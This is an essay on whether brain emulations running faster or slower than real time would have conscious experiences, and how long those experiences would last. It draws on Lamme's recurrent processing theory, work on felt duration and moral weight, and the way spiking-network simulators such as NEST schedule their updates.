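# Brain Emulations at Other Speeds: Recurrent Processing Theory, Experienced Duration and Moral Weight

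## Recurrent processing theory and the speed of an emulation

Recurrent processing theory is a neuroscientific theory of conscious perception, especially vision. Victor Lamme of the University of Amsterdam based it on recordings from the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that handles sight. He holds that a person consciously sees something when areas of the visual cortex send signals back and forth, and that signals passing only upward from one area to the next are not enough. In a human brain, this exchange begins roughly a tenth of a second after a stimulus.

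A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would and for the same internal reasons. Nobody has built one of a human brain. Such an emulation could run slower or faster than the brain itself. It might take seventeen minutes to do what the brain does in a second, or a minute and a half to do a day's thinking, and an operator could pause and restart it. The timings in recurrent processing theory are given in milliseconds, which for an emulation could mean either simulated time inside the model or time on a clock in the server room. The choice bears on how long an emulation's pains and pleasures last, and perhaps on how much they matter.

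### What the theory claims

In *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, Lamme and Roelfsema (2000) analysed how soon neurons in different visual areas respond to an image. In the feedforward sweep, activity runs quickly through many areas in one direction, from lower to higher. Horizontal connections within an area and feedback connections from higher areas to lower ones then change which features those neurons respond to. This two-way exchange of signals is called recurrent processing.

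A theory of consciousness grew out of that physiology. Lamme restates it in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025), in which defenders of five rival theories each set out their own. He writes that until about 100 ms after an image appears, the feedforward sweep extracts features such as motion, orientation and colour. Higher areas then send signals back to lower ones, and the repeated exchange lets simple and complex features influence one another. For example, a neuron that responds to a short line may fire differently depending on whether the line belongs to a figure or to its background. Lamme credits this local recurrent processing with grouping and binding, which turn a collection of features into a scene. When the exchange spreads as far as the frontal regions, it becomes widespread recurrent processing, and the viewer can now attend to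 the stimulus, hold it in memory and report seeing it.

Lamme's distinctive claim is that experience begins before that last step, though he says only that local recurrence "might already be sufficient" for a conscious percept. In his account, widespread recurrence adds only access, which lets people think about and report what they were already seeing. The feedforward sweep stays unconscious even when it reaches the frontal areas that prepare actions. Because the sweep can go that far and remain unconscious, Lamme now counts four stages, with local recurrence third. *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (Lamme, 2018) counted three, with local recurrence second, so it is safer to refer to the stages by name than by number.

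He traces the separation of experience from report to experiments in which monkeys signalled with eye movements whether they had seen a stimulus. Recurrent activity in their visual cortex correlated with how visible the stimulus was, but their reports could stop matching that activity when their decision criterion changed. The published study, *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (2001), also found that neural activity later than 100 ms decreased selectively when a monkey missed the stimulus.

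*Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010), a reply to Lamme, questions whether it is either. People may take in the gist of a scene by feedforward processing alone, in which case recurrence is not necessary. Recurrent processing also occurs in visual cortex for objects the viewer does not consciously see, which would mean it is not sufficient. Defenders of other theories would say that Lamme's local recurrence is a preconscious or unconscious state, since the subject can neither report it nor form a thought about it. Lamme himself grants that the dispute over how to define consciousness becomes "almost a matter of taste". We can leave that dispute unsettled and still ask what the theory, if it is true, implies for a brain emulation that runs at a different speed.

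The question arises only if the theory allows that a computer could be conscious. The comparative table in Mudrik and colleagues lists the theory's metaphysical commitment as functionalism, the view that a process is conscious because of what it does. On that reading, recurrent exchange between neurons is only the way most brains carry out the process, and a computer made of silicon could be conscious too. The same table includes integrated information theory, whose defenders identify an experience with a structure of causes and effects and deny that it is a computation, a function or a process. Someone who held that view would have to examine the machine, not the program, to decide whether an emulation was conscious.

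### Emulation, simulated time and the speed factor

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes a simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from an emulation, which mimics its internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of description. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same distinction with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory, or report that it had none, because it would contain a copy of the causal structure that stores memories.

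Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Let a system have a state x(t), which changes under an input I by a rule f:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

A second system emulates the first if its states change by the same rule, possibly after a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The t in this definition counts steps, so it gives the order of the states but not how long a computer spends between one state and the next. Accordingly, Sandberg and Bostrom call an emulation successful if it produces the same behaviour as the original, "possibly with a speed difference".

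It is uncertain whether emulations will run faster or slower than biological brains, but the early ones may well be slow. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the existing human-scale runs as feasibility tests with simplified biology, and report that simulating even a mammalian brain in real time strains memory and the links between processors.

Three definitions make the difference precise. Simulated time is time as counted inside the model, where a neuron's time constants keep their biological values: a membrane that takes 20 ms to settle in the brain takes 20 ms of simulated time at every speed. Physical time, or wall-clock time, is what a clock beside the hardware measures. The speed factor k is the number of simulated seconds per physical second. If k is constant, then

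T_sim = k × T_phys

and if k varies, T_sim is the integral of k over physical time. Suppose an emulation runs for 10 seconds at k = 1, stands paused for a minute at k = 0, and then runs for 10 seconds at k = 0.5. It has got through 10 + 0 + 5 = 15 simulated seconds in 80 physical ones. (Simulators advance in small steps, so in practice k is an average over many of them.)

The time a stretch of simulated activity takes on the machine is its simulated duration divided by k, so 100 ms of recurrent processing takes 100 seconds at k = 0.001 and 0.1 ms at k = 1000.

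| Simulated event | Physical time at k = 0.001 | At k = 1 | At k = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nerve impulse, about 1 ms | 1 s | 1 ms | 0.001 ms |
| 100 ms of recurrent processing | 100 s | 100 ms | 0.1 ms |
| An hour of experience, by the model's clock | about 42 days | 1 hour | 3.6 s |

In these cases of uniform scaling, every rate changes by the same factor and every delay by its inverse, so all the ratios stay the same. An engineer watching the slow machine would wait 100 seconds for the feedforward sweep and another 100 seconds for the first 100 ms of recurrence. In the model's own time, recurrence would still begin 100 ms after the stimulus. If the emulation's surroundings are also simulated and slow down with it, no neuron in the model behaves differently.

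### Four meanings of "how long it lasts"

Suppose an emulation at k = 0.001 has a headache, and the model's clock counts ten minutes from the headache's start to its end. How long did the headache last?

The headache's physical duration is 10,000 minutes, or just under a week, and its simulated duration is ten minutes. Its judged duration is how long the subject believes it lasted. There is little room for dispute about this, because the emulation reaches its estimate by the same steps as the original brain would. Unless it can see an outside clock, it will give the same answer, about ten minutes. Felt duration is how long the headache seems while the subject is having it, and the disagreement is about whether this matches the ten minutes or the week.

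In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2023), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen gives a reason not to infer felt duration from judged duration. He imagines someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes before, during and afterwards that the pain lasts no more than five. Her mistake surely leaves her no better off. Some experiments also support the distinction. People's reports that time is dragging or flying are unrelated to their estimates of how long a tone lasts, at least for tones of up to half a minute, though the two are related at longer durations. People with depression tend to feel that time passes slowly, yet their estimates of duration do not differ significantly from other people's. This evidence is modest and relies on self-report. Mogensen notes that psychologists have published almost nothing on felt duration as distinct from judged duration, and he cites a survey expressing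 doubt that an experiment could ever distinguish an effect on experience from an effect on how people choose their answers.

Felt duration is also harder to compare between minds than within one. An emulation at k = 1000 would presumably not feel that time was crawling, because time seems neither fast nor slow to a mind that has always perceived the world in the same way. Mogensen suggests finding the psychological variables whose changes make time feel slow or fast to a single person, then asking whether their normal values differ between kinds of mind. He allows that there may be several such variables, and that some may not matter to wellbeing.

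No one feels the length of an hour all at once. The longest stretch of time that a person can experience as a whole is called the specious present, and philosophers usually put it at less than a second. Mogensen proposes that the felt duration of anything longer is the sum of the felt durations of its parts. A creature that remembers nothing from even a second ago cannot tell two minutes of pain from one, but two minutes are surely worse for it. Summing over the parts explains how that can be so even if felt duration is what counts.

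### The time a process takes and the time it represents

Experiences have durations, and they are also about things that have durations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neuropsychologist Marcel Kinsbourne emphasized this distinction in *Time and the Observer* (1992), using an example from the British Empire before the telegraph. British soldiers died at the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, fifteen days after the signing of a peace treaty that they had not yet heard of. Dennett and Kinsbourne imagine news of the battle reaching Calcutta on day 35 and news of the treaty arriving by a slower route on day 40. The commander there can still tell that the treaty came first, because the letters are dated. The time a letter represents is therefore distinct from the time it arrives.

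They apply the same distinction to the brain. Every signal in a nervous system takes time, so it has a beginning and an end, but its beginning need not represent the beginning of the event. Saying "a bright, brief flash of red light" takes longer than the flash did, and the word "bright" does not represent the flash's onset. Similarly, the brain can represent A as earlier than B without first representing A and then B. The philosopher Hugh Mellor had assumed the opposite, that to see one event precede another, a person must see the first and then the second.

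This distinction supplies two figures, but an emulation needs three. If a flash lasts 50 ms and sets off recurrent processing that lasts 200 ms, then in an emulation at k = 0.001 the represented time is still 50 ms, the simulated duration of the processing is 200 ms, and its physical duration is 200 seconds. Simulated duration belongs to the process and represented time to its content, but they are easily confused because both look like time "in the model".

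Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument shows that a process taking 200 seconds doesn't by itself make it an experience of something 200 seconds long. It leaves open whether the length of the process affects how long the experience seems. They mostly considered the order and onset of events within about a second, in brains running at their normal speed.

### Physical duration and relativity

Someone might object that a process has no single physical duration. In special relativity, observers in relative motion measure different times between the same two events. If an emulation's headache lasts a week by one clock and two weeks by another, physical time seems a poor basis for experienced duration.

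Mogensen answers the objection, for pains in general, by appealing to proper time, which is the time shown by an ideal clock that travels with the system. For a system moving at speed v, proper time is the integral of √(1 − v²/c²) over an outside observer's time t, where c is the speed of light. Observers disagree about v and t but get the same value for the integral. If the computer is on a spacecraft moving at 87 per cent of the speed of light, and 100 ms of recurrent processing takes 100 seconds by the ship's clock, observers on the ground will measure about 200 seconds but agree that the ship's clock advanced by 100. The physical duration of a process in an emulation is the proper time of its hardware, and k, which compares simulated time with a clock beside that hardware, is the same for every observer.

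A slow emulation therefore differs from a case of time dilation. A living brain aboard the same ship would lag behind clocks on the ground but keep pace with the clock next to it, whereas an emulation at k = 0.001 lags behind even the clock next to it, and relativity does not remove that lag.

### Experience and moral weight

Mogensen argues that a pain that feels longer is not, on that ground alone, worse for the person who has it, though he accepts that the opposite view is intuitive. Most people who have thought about fast digital minds find it natural to measure those minds' lives by the inner clock. If an emulation at k = 1000 suffers for an hour of simulated time, it seems callous to reply that the suffering lasted only 3.6 seconds. The intuition is that a life goes well or badly from the point of view of the one who lives it, so the duration that counts must be the experienced one.

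If he is even possibly right, we can't judge how bad an emulation's pain is just from how long it feels. Somebody could hold that the slow emulation's headache feels like ten minutes and still think that a week of pain has taken place. Which time experience follows is therefore a separate question from which time sets its moral weight.

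## What the theory says about time

Lamme reports his findings in milliseconds, as physiologists do, so we can't tell from the units alone whether he thinks physical time matters to experience. He comes closest to the question in *The Crack of Dawn* (2015), which examines which visual functions require consciousness. He compares clear cases of sight with clear cases of its absence, such as anaesthesia, images that people cannot detect at all, and blindness caused by damage to the primary visual cortex. Much of vision continues without consciousness. Most neurons in an anaesthetised animal's visual cortex remain as selective for particular features as when it is awake, and some patients can guess the colour or direction of things they deny seeing. But the visual system tends to lose perceptual organization, the grouping of an image's parts and the separation of a figure from its background.

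Lamme doubts that a visual function's complexity determines whether it depends on consciousness. Recognising a face looks harder than separating a figure from its background, yet a brain region that specialises in faces responds just as strongly to faces the viewer cannot see. He proposes that a function may depend on consciousness because of how far signals must travel in the brain, how many processing steps they go through and "hence how much time it takes to complete". His thesis is that conscious representations depend on "spatio-temporally extended neural processing mediated by recurrent interactions", though he adds that how extended the processing must be "remains to be specified".

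### Distance, steps and time

In a brain, the three quantities usually rise together. To settle whether a line belongs to a figure or to the background, the visual system must send signals across the cortex, about 20 mm for one of the figures Lamme discusses. Feedback fibres carry signals at about 3.5 metres per second and would cover that distance in 6 ms. Horizontal fibres are about ten times slower and would need nearly 60 ms. The neurons at each stage also take time to respond, and in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), Lamme allows 10 ms for each level of the visual system. At that rate, the 100 to 150 ms he gives the whole brain to register a new image amounts to ten to fifteen levels.

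We can write the time taken by a chain of steps as

T = Σ (dᵢ/vᵢ + τᵢ)

where dᵢ is the distance a signal travels in step i, vᵢ is its speed, and τᵢ is the time the receiving neurons need to respond. Recurrent signals overlap, so the sum is a simplification, but it shows why the quantities are hard to separate in a brain. Extra steps add terms to the sum, and longer paths make the terms larger.

An emulation separates steps, distance and time. It keeps every step, and it keeps T in simulated time, but dᵢ/vᵢ is only a delay stored in the model, so no signal has to travel 20 mm. Two neurons from opposite ends of the visual cortex may be stored next to each other in memory or in different cabinets, and an engineer could move them without changing the simulated delay between them. The whole chain takes T/k in physical time. If Lamme's thesis is about steps, a faithful emulation satisfies it at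 any speed. If it is about distance, we would have to check the machine's physical layout, and if it is about time, we need to know whether he means simulated or physical time.

The same paper contains two further theses, neither of which refers to clock time. The first is that the brain needs consciousness when no single dedicated module can represent something and several modules have to interact. The second is that this interaction triggers learning, in which the brain builds new connections that will later do the same job unconsciously. A visual problem that once needed long and elaborate processing then takes a few milliseconds. Practice reduces both the processing time and the number of steps, so we cannot tell from this case which reduction makes the processing unconscious.

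### Plants and supercomputers

Lamme considers speed only in a footnote, where he writes that it "could even be" critical that an exchange of information extends over a particular time and space. If the same amount of information passed much more slowly, as in a plant, or much faster, as in a supercomputer, no conscious sensation would follow. He says the same of an exchange confined to a microchip or spread over the internet.

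This footnote is the closest Lamme comes to answering our question, and on a plain reading it favours physical time. An emulation at k = 1000 has the right durations by its own clock, and if that were enough, Lamme's worry about supercomputers would make no sense. However, the footnote makes physical time a condition for having any experience, not the measure of how long an experience lasts. The slow emulation would then have no headache at all, rather than one lasting ten minutes or a week. An emulation running at exactly the speed of a brain might not be conscious either, if its hardware were the wrong size.

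I would be a mistake to build much on this.

Lamme gives no range of acceptable speeds and no argument that one exists. Plants and supercomputers also differ from brains in much more than speed. The footnote holds constant only the amount of information exchanged, whereas an emulation would also preserve which neuron affects which, and in what order. In the preceding footnote, he similarly speculates about whether a large enough piece of cortex kept alive in a dish might be conscious.

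Lamme's other statements lean towards functionalism. Mudrik and colleagues list the theory as functionalist, and *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (2020) distinguishes stages of vision by what the visual system does in each. In 2015 Lamme claimed that conscious vision occurs wherever incremental grouping and segregation occur, whether or not the subject can report it. He was thinking of split-brain patients, animals and people in a vegetative state. But he also cites a computer model of three visual areas, built from simulated spiking neurons, that uses recurrent signals to separate figures from backgrounds. Taken literally, his claim would make that model conscious.

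Lamme doesn't discuss this consequence, but in 2018 he raised the general problem by asking whether theories of consciousness need a further ingredient to set a lower bound on which beings or devices are conscious. A minimum size or a range of permitted speeds could serve as that ingredient, but it would need independent support. Otherwise it would only be a way to exclude unwanted cases.

### Evidence that extent matters

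Lamme's claims about time rest mainly on a 2014 experiment by Faivre and Koch. They used continuous flash suppression, in which a rapid stream of bright patches shown to one eye hides an image shown to the other. They measured whether the hidden stimuli affected how people perceived a visible stimulus shown afterwards. Lamme reports that people's brains integrated the hidden motion over intervals of 100 ms but not 400, 800 or 1,200 ms. This held both for simple apparent motion and for figures that moved like a person walking.

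The result suggests that vision needs consciousness to connect events that are far apart in time. It doesn't show how long recurrent processing must last before someone sees anything, because the intervals describe the timing of the stimuli, not of the brain's processing. The interval beyond which consciousness is needed could also lie anywhere between 100 and 400 ms.

The evidence about distance comes from patients with severe brain injuries. King and colleagues (2013) recorded electrical activity from the scalp and converted the signal at each electrode into a series of simple shapes, such as up-down-up, over various intervals. They calculated how much the shapes at different electrodes varied together, excluding what the spread of current through the head alone would produce. This measure of shared information, at distances of 10 cm or more, distinguished minimally conscious patients from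 those in a vegetative state and helped predict which vegetative patients would later wake. It hardly mattered where in the brain the exchange took place. Lamme concludes that whenever neurons share information over 10 cm or more, "there is consciousness".

That is a bold conclusion to draw from a correlation in injured brains. A brain that can coordinate activity across ten centimetres of cortex, which is a long way, has presumably kept many other abilities that a badly injured one has lost. The method also offers little support for a fixed physical speed. An up-down-up pattern stays the same when the recording runs a thousand times slower, provided the intervals used to find it are a thousand times longer.

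Lamme also cites Bekinschtein and colleagues (2009) for the claim that neural interactions extend over less and less time as patients go from the healthy waking state towards coma. Mudrik and colleagues describe a visual version of that study's test, used with monkeys. The monkeys got used to seeing three identical pictures followed by a different one, but occasionally saw four identical pictures. The fourth picture then matched the three before it but broke the longer pattern. To register the change, a brain has to retain information across the whole sequence. The test again concerns how much of the past a brain can use in processing the present, and a slow emulation watching an equally slow sequence would face the same task.

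### When recurrent processing begins

Lamme's varying figures for the feedforward sweep suggest that the theory contains no threshold in milliseconds. He allowed 100 to 150 ms in 2006 and "100 ms or less" in 2015, and in Mudrik and colleagues he writes that the sweep may reach the frontal motor areas at about 200 ms. The figures differ partly because they refer to different destinations. A signal needs less time to activate neurons that respond to faces than to reach the areas that prepare a movement.

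Transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a brief magnetic pulse over the scalp disrupts the neurons beneath it, allows a more direct test of what happens at these moments. According to Lamme, a pulse over the back of the head about 100 ms after a stimulus disrupts awareness of it. For higher visual areas, the effective pulse comes earlier. The sweep reaches those areas later, so if it were all that mattered, the effective pulse should come later too. Lamme infers that the pulses mainly interrupt feedback on its way from higher areas to the primary visual cortex.

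*The unproductive search for simple solutions to consciousness* (2020), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, describes the result of a later experiment as evidence against Lamme. The experimenters used a pulse at 110 ms to suppress conscious perception, and added another either earlier, during the sweep, or later. They expected the early pulse to do more harm to unconscious discrimination and the later one to do more harm to conscious experience. The early pulse disrupted both unconscious and conscious perception. Lamme could reasonably reply that recurrent processing works on what the sweep delivers, so damage to the sweep should damage everything after it. Still, the result makes it harder to assign conscious and unconscious vision to separate time windows.

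The timing of later processing also depends on what a person is looking at. In *Recurrent processes support a cascade of hierarchical decisions*, Gwilliams and King (2020) recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 17 people as they looked at briefly flashed characters. Some characters were clearly letters or digits, and others were ambiguous, such as a shape partway between an E and a 6. The sweep ran through the visual pathways within 150 to 200 ms, and widespread activity continued until 500 or 600 ms. Decoding from these recordings worked best at 120 ms for the character's position, 225 ms for its identity, 370 ms for whether the person took it for a letter or a digit, and 590 ms for how ambiguous it was. People identified clear characters in 624 ms on average and the most ambiguous ones in 690 ms.

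Gwilliams and King point out that a purely feedforward network has a fixed number of stages, which makes it hard to explain why recognition takes longer on some trials than on others. A recurrent network can keep exchanging signals until it settles. On this account, the extra 66 ms reflects extra processing, which an emulation would also need at any speed. The study is about perceptual decisions, and Lamme would assign much of the later activity to access. But the brain distinguished letters from digits even on trials where people watched without pressing a button, so that stage was not just preparation for a response.

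Lamme accepts that the timing varies. In *Predictive Coding Is Unconscious, so that Consciousness Happens Now* (2015), he discusses an experiment in which signs of conscious recognition appeared at 200 ms when people had suitable prior information about a letter, and at 300 ms when they did not. Degraded images delay recurrent signals in monkeys, and the delay also varies from trial to trial and from person to person. He claims only that consciousness "comes after feedforward processing, and as soon as recurrent processing emerges", and denies that he ever proposed a fixed moment for it. An emulation preserves this order of processing at every speed.

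In one of his examples, Jolij and colleagues (2011) found that when recurrent signals came earlier or later, people's judgements of which stimuli were simultaneous shifted too. Because these judgements compare one stimulus with another, the finding shows that relative delays within a brain affect experience. Both sides can accept this, and it doesn't show that experience is tied more closely to clock time.

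### How much recurrence is enough?

The objections in *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* bear on time. One is that the sweep alone can give people the gist of a scene. Lamme's work supplies the reply that extracting a category is not yet seeing. Face-selective neurons in monkeys signal "face" with their first impulses, but they distinguish expressions and viewpoints only about 50 ms later, and they represent a face's identity independently of viewpoint later still. In Lamme's view, seeing a face includes all of this. The reply shows that the sweep delivers less than a full percept, but not that the little it delivers is always unconscious.

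When the brain shows recurrence in response to objects that people seem not to see consciously, Lamme usually answers that they may have seen the objects and failed to report them. He describes an experiment in which volunteers concentrated on a stream of letters while square figures appeared around it. Half of them later said they hadn't noticed the squares, although their brains showed recurrent interactions in response. Perhaps they saw the squares and forgot them. This answer works less well for perceptual suppression, because Lamme himself counts continuous flash suppression as a case where conscious vision is really absent.

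He could instead say that recurrence in suppressed vision is too weak or too brief. In 2006 he wrote of recurrent interactions "of sufficient strength", and the 2015 thesis requires them to be extended. But then the theory needs a minimum, expressed in some unit. If the unit is a physical millisecond, the fast emulation may fall short. If it is a processing step, or a multiple of some other delay in the brain, the emulation meets the minimum whenever the original brain would.

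In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2018) argue on mathematical grounds that recurrent processing cannot explain consciousness. The title refers to a standard construction in which a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps is unfolded into a feedforward network with a separate layer for each step. Both networks give the same outputs. The unfolded network could also match the original in steps and time and still contain no recurrence, so Lamme's thesis can't be only about steps and time. An emulation isn't unfolded in this way, because it repeatedly updates the same model neurons and lets them influence one another.

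### Milliseconds, steps or ratios

Suppose, for illustration, that conscious vision requires at least 100 ms of processing in a human brain. If each step takes 10 ms and a neuron's membrane settles in 20 ms, the requirement could take any of three forms.

| Minimum requirement | Human brain | Emulation at k = 0.001 | Emulation at k = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms of physical time | 100 ms | 100 s | 0.1 ms |
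| Ten processing steps | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Five times the membrane's settling time | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fast emulation fails only the requirement in the top row. The slow one exceeds that requirement a thousandfold, so a minimum in milliseconds would not exclude slow emulations. Excluding them would require a maximum as well, as Lamme's remark about plants implies.

None of the experiments above can show which row is correct. Each compares people or animals whose neurons work at roughly the normal pace, and in such brains a process that takes longer usually also involves more steps and lasts for more membrane settling times. The results are consistent with a threshold in physical milliseconds, but they fit the alternatives just as well.

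Lamme has noticed a related problem, which is that prolonged neural activity might be enough by itself to make a face visible. The longer a face-selective neuron stays active, the more visible the face tends to be, but recurrence always accompanies such prolonged activity. He suggests interrupting feedback to the primary visual cortex with magnetic pulses while recording from the face-selective neurons. This experiment could show whether visibility depends on duration or recurrence. If duration matters, the experiment could not show whether it is physical duration or the ratio of that duration to the timing of other brain processes, because those processes would still run at their usual speed.

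The theory gives some reason to prefer a ratio. Lamme thinks recurrence matters partly because it keeps the neurons on both sides of a synapse active at the same time, which is the condition for strengthening the connection between them. Whether two neurons are active at the same time depends on how long each stays active and how long the synapse remains responsive, compared with the delay between the signals. If this is why recurrence matters, absolute durations in milliseconds don't matter in themselves. The argument depends on that premise, however, and Lamme concedes that the link between consciousness and learning is controversial.

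Global neuronal workspace theory, a rival theory that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene defends in Mudrik and colleagues, is more explicit about timing. It holds that a stimulus becomes conscious when a network of widely connected neurons broadcasts it across the brain, and that these neurons must stay active for at least 100 to 200 ms. Dehaene also holds that a machine could in principle implement the same architecture, but he doesn't say that it would need the same minimum time. Even this explicit minimum may therefore describe only how long the process takes in brains.

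Lamme says less about how long an experience feels. In a commentary on his 2015 paper, the neuroscientist Melloni argues that the brain integrates information across successive moments and that this creates the flow of experience. Lamme replies that consciousness takes snapshots. Our eyes jump about three times a second, each jump brings a largely new scene, and even motion reaches us as a momentary signal that something is moving. If he is right, an hour of looking around contains about 10,800 snapshots, one per fixation. An emulation at k = 1000 would get through them in 3.6 seconds of physical time. If felt duration depended on the number of snapshots, the hour would still feel like an hour. But Lamme doesn't claim that felt duration depends on this number, and he doesn't say how long a single snapshot would seem to last if a slow machine took several minutes to produce it.

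## How a simulator moves its clock forward

A slow machine that takes several minutes to compute one snapshot spends them repeating a short routine hundreds or thousands of times. Anyone who thinks that physical time matters to experience needs to know what the hardware is doing during those minutes. A good example is NEST, an open-source program that neuroscientists use to simulate networks of spiking neurons, which are model neurons that communicate by brief impulses called spikes.

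### One cycle

NEST stores a few numbers for each neuron, above all the voltage across its membrane. It usually updates them every 0.1 ms of simulated time, according to *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021). In a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest models, each update follows a rule of this form:

V(t + h) = V(t) × e^(−h/τ) + input

Here V is the voltage above its resting value, h is the time step and τ is the membrane's time constant. If h is 0.1 ms and τ is 20 ms, each step keeps 99.5 per cent of V and adds any input that has just arrived. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and the program resets V. NEST updates a synapse, the connection between two neurons, only when a spike arrives at it.

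Spikes take time to reach their targets, and simulators make use of this delay. NEST's processors save up spikes and exchange them in batches, once per communication interval. The shortest connection delay in the network sets the length of this interval. *Event-based update of synapses in voltage-based learning rules* (2020) explains that the wait does no harm because a spike emitted at time t cannot affect any other neuron until t plus the shortest delay.

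*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) divides the cycle into four phases. In the update phase, each processor advances its neurons through the interval and records which ones fire. In the collocate phase, it packs the spikes into buffers, which the processors exchange in the communicate phase. In the deliver phase, each processor looks up the connections of every neuron that fired. For each connection, it adds the synapse's strength to the target neuron's list of future inputs, in the slot for the time the spike is due.

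The speed factor follows from the length of a cycle. If the communication interval is d and the machine takes a physical time W to complete all four phases, then

k = d/W

If each cycle advances the simulation by 1 ms, a machine that needs one second per cycle runs at k = 0.001. To run at k = 1000, it would have to finish each cycle in one microsecond.

### One spike up and back

In this example, a neuron L in a lower visual area and a neuron H in a higher one are connected in both directions. The step is 0.1 ms and the communication interval is 1 ms. Each connection has a delay of 6 ms, about the time a signal takes to travel 20 mm through cortex along a feedback fibre.

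Suppose L fires at 2.3 ms. When the program finishes the interval at 3.0 ms, the processors exchange their spikes. The processor that holds H receives L's identifying number, finds the connection and adds its strength to H's slot for 8.3 ms, 53 steps ahead. L's spike is now only a number in that slot, where it stays for more than five intervals. At 8.3 ms the program adds the number to H's voltage. Suppose this and other inputs bring H to its threshold at 12.6 ms. The exchange at 13.0 ms carries H's spike back, and at 18.6 ms it changes L's voltage.

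This round trip takes 16.3 ms of simulated time, or 163 steps for each neuron. The processors exchange spikes 16 times during it, but only two of those exchanges carry spikes from this loop. At k = 0.001, the trip takes 16.3 seconds of real time. A hundred milliseconds of simulated recurrent processing would include 1,000 steps for each neuron, 100 exchanges and about six round trips.

If L and H are on different processors, a message physically passes from one processor to the other. Whether they are on different processors depends on how the program distributes its neurons, not on where they lie in the brain. Schöfmann and colleagues assign neurons to processors in turn, so neighbours in the cortex can end up on different processors. If L and H share a processor, the loop can close without any signal leaving that processor, because one operation writes a number to memory and a later one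 reads it.

### Which neuron comes first

Within an interval, the program can compute neurons in any order. It could take L through all ten steps from 2.1 to 3.0 ms before starting on H. It would compute L's state at 3.0 ms in its tenth operation, before H's state at 2.1 ms in its eleventh.

The result is still correct. Let an interval begin at time T and last for d, the shortest delay in the network. H's state at any time t in that interval depends on its own state at T and on spikes that other neurons emitted no later than t − d. Because t is at most T + d, those spikes were emitted by T, and the processors have already exchanged them. Nothing L does after T can affect H before the interval ends. *Efficient communication in distributed simulations of spiking neuronal networks with gap junctions* (Jordan, Helias and colleagues, 2020) describes the neurons as decoupled for the duration of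 the shortest delay.

In the middle of a cycle, the model therefore has no single simulated time, because some neurons have reached the end of the interval while others are still at its beginning. All the neurons reach the same simulated time at every exchange, so they are never more than one interval apart. But with a 1 ms interval at k = 0.001, the first neuron that the program updates could reach the end of the interval almost a second of physical time before the last.

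Programmers can make the interval as short as a single step, as Schöfmann and colleagues do, but frequent exchanges slow the simulation down. *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, a review of simulation software, describes a test network that ran about 1.3 times slower than real time when its shortest delay was 1 ms, and about 7.3 times slower when that delay was 0.125 ms.

Processors can also send each other messages well before the simulated moment when those messages take effect. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of the same name that ran on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. The simulator sends urgent spikes first, then uses any spare capacity to send spikes that are not due until later steps. The delays in its whole-brain model average about 76 steps and go up to 354, so it often has plenty of time to send them. Like the dated letters in Dennett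 and Kinsbourne's example, each spike carries the time at which it should count, and the program applies it then, however early it arrived.

There is some direct evidence that the machine's schedule leaves the simulated history unchanged. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) inserted a small test network into a simulation running on thousands of graphics processors, and ran the same network on conventional processors. Over one simulated second, the two versions produced spikes at the same simulated times, to the millisecond.

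### Connections without a delay

Some neurons influence each other continuously, not only when they spike. They are connected by gap junctions, direct electrical links whose current depends on the difference between the two cells' voltages. To compute either cell, the program needs the other cell's voltage at the same moment, so it cannot finish one before starting the other.

Hahne and colleagues dealt with this in *A unified framework for spiking and gap-junction interactions* (2015) by adding a method called waveform relaxation to NEST. The program computes each cell through the interval using a guess for the other cell's voltage. The processors then exchange results, and the program recomputes the interval from the start with the better values. It repeats this until the solution meets an accuracy criterion.

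To see how the repetition converges, suppose two linked cells begin an interval at 10 and 0 mV, and each ends it at 90 per cent of its own starting voltage plus 10 per cent of the other's final voltage. Neither final voltage is known yet, so the program uses the starting voltages as its first guess.

| Pass | First cell at end of interval | Second cell at end of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 10 mV | 0 mV |
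| 1 | 9 mV | 1 mV |
| 2 | 9.1 mV | 0.9 mV |
| 3 | 9.09 mV | 0.91 mV |
| 4 | 9.091 mV | 0.909 mV |

If the program stops once neither voltage changes by more than 0.005 mV from one pass to the next, it keeps the results of the fourth pass. The real method uses the voltages throughout the interval, not just at its end. *Integration of Continuous-Time Dynamics in a Spiking Neural Network Simulator* extends this method to networks whose neurons continuously influence one another through their firing rates.

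Waveform relaxation repeats computation as well as changing its order. In the example, the machine computes the same simulated millisecond four times and discards three of the results. An emulation that included gap junctions might therefore contain several physical versions of each moment, only one of which affected what came next.

### Circuits that physically feed back

In a digital machine, a feedback loop consists of stored values and rules for updating them. BrainScaleS, a system built for brain models, instead gives each model neuron its own analogue circuit. The circuit's voltage rises and falls as a membrane's would, and when it reaches a threshold, the circuit sends a pulse over a network on the same silicon wafer. Other circuits respond, and their pulses can return to the first. All the circuits change at once, so there is no routine that sets the order in which neurons update.

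BrainScaleS runs at k = 10,000 (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025, *Constructive community race*). At that speed, a 20 ms membrane time constant lasts 2 microseconds, and the round trip between L and H would take 1.63 microseconds. BrainScaleS is probably the closest thing we have to a piece of brain that physically works the same way but faster.

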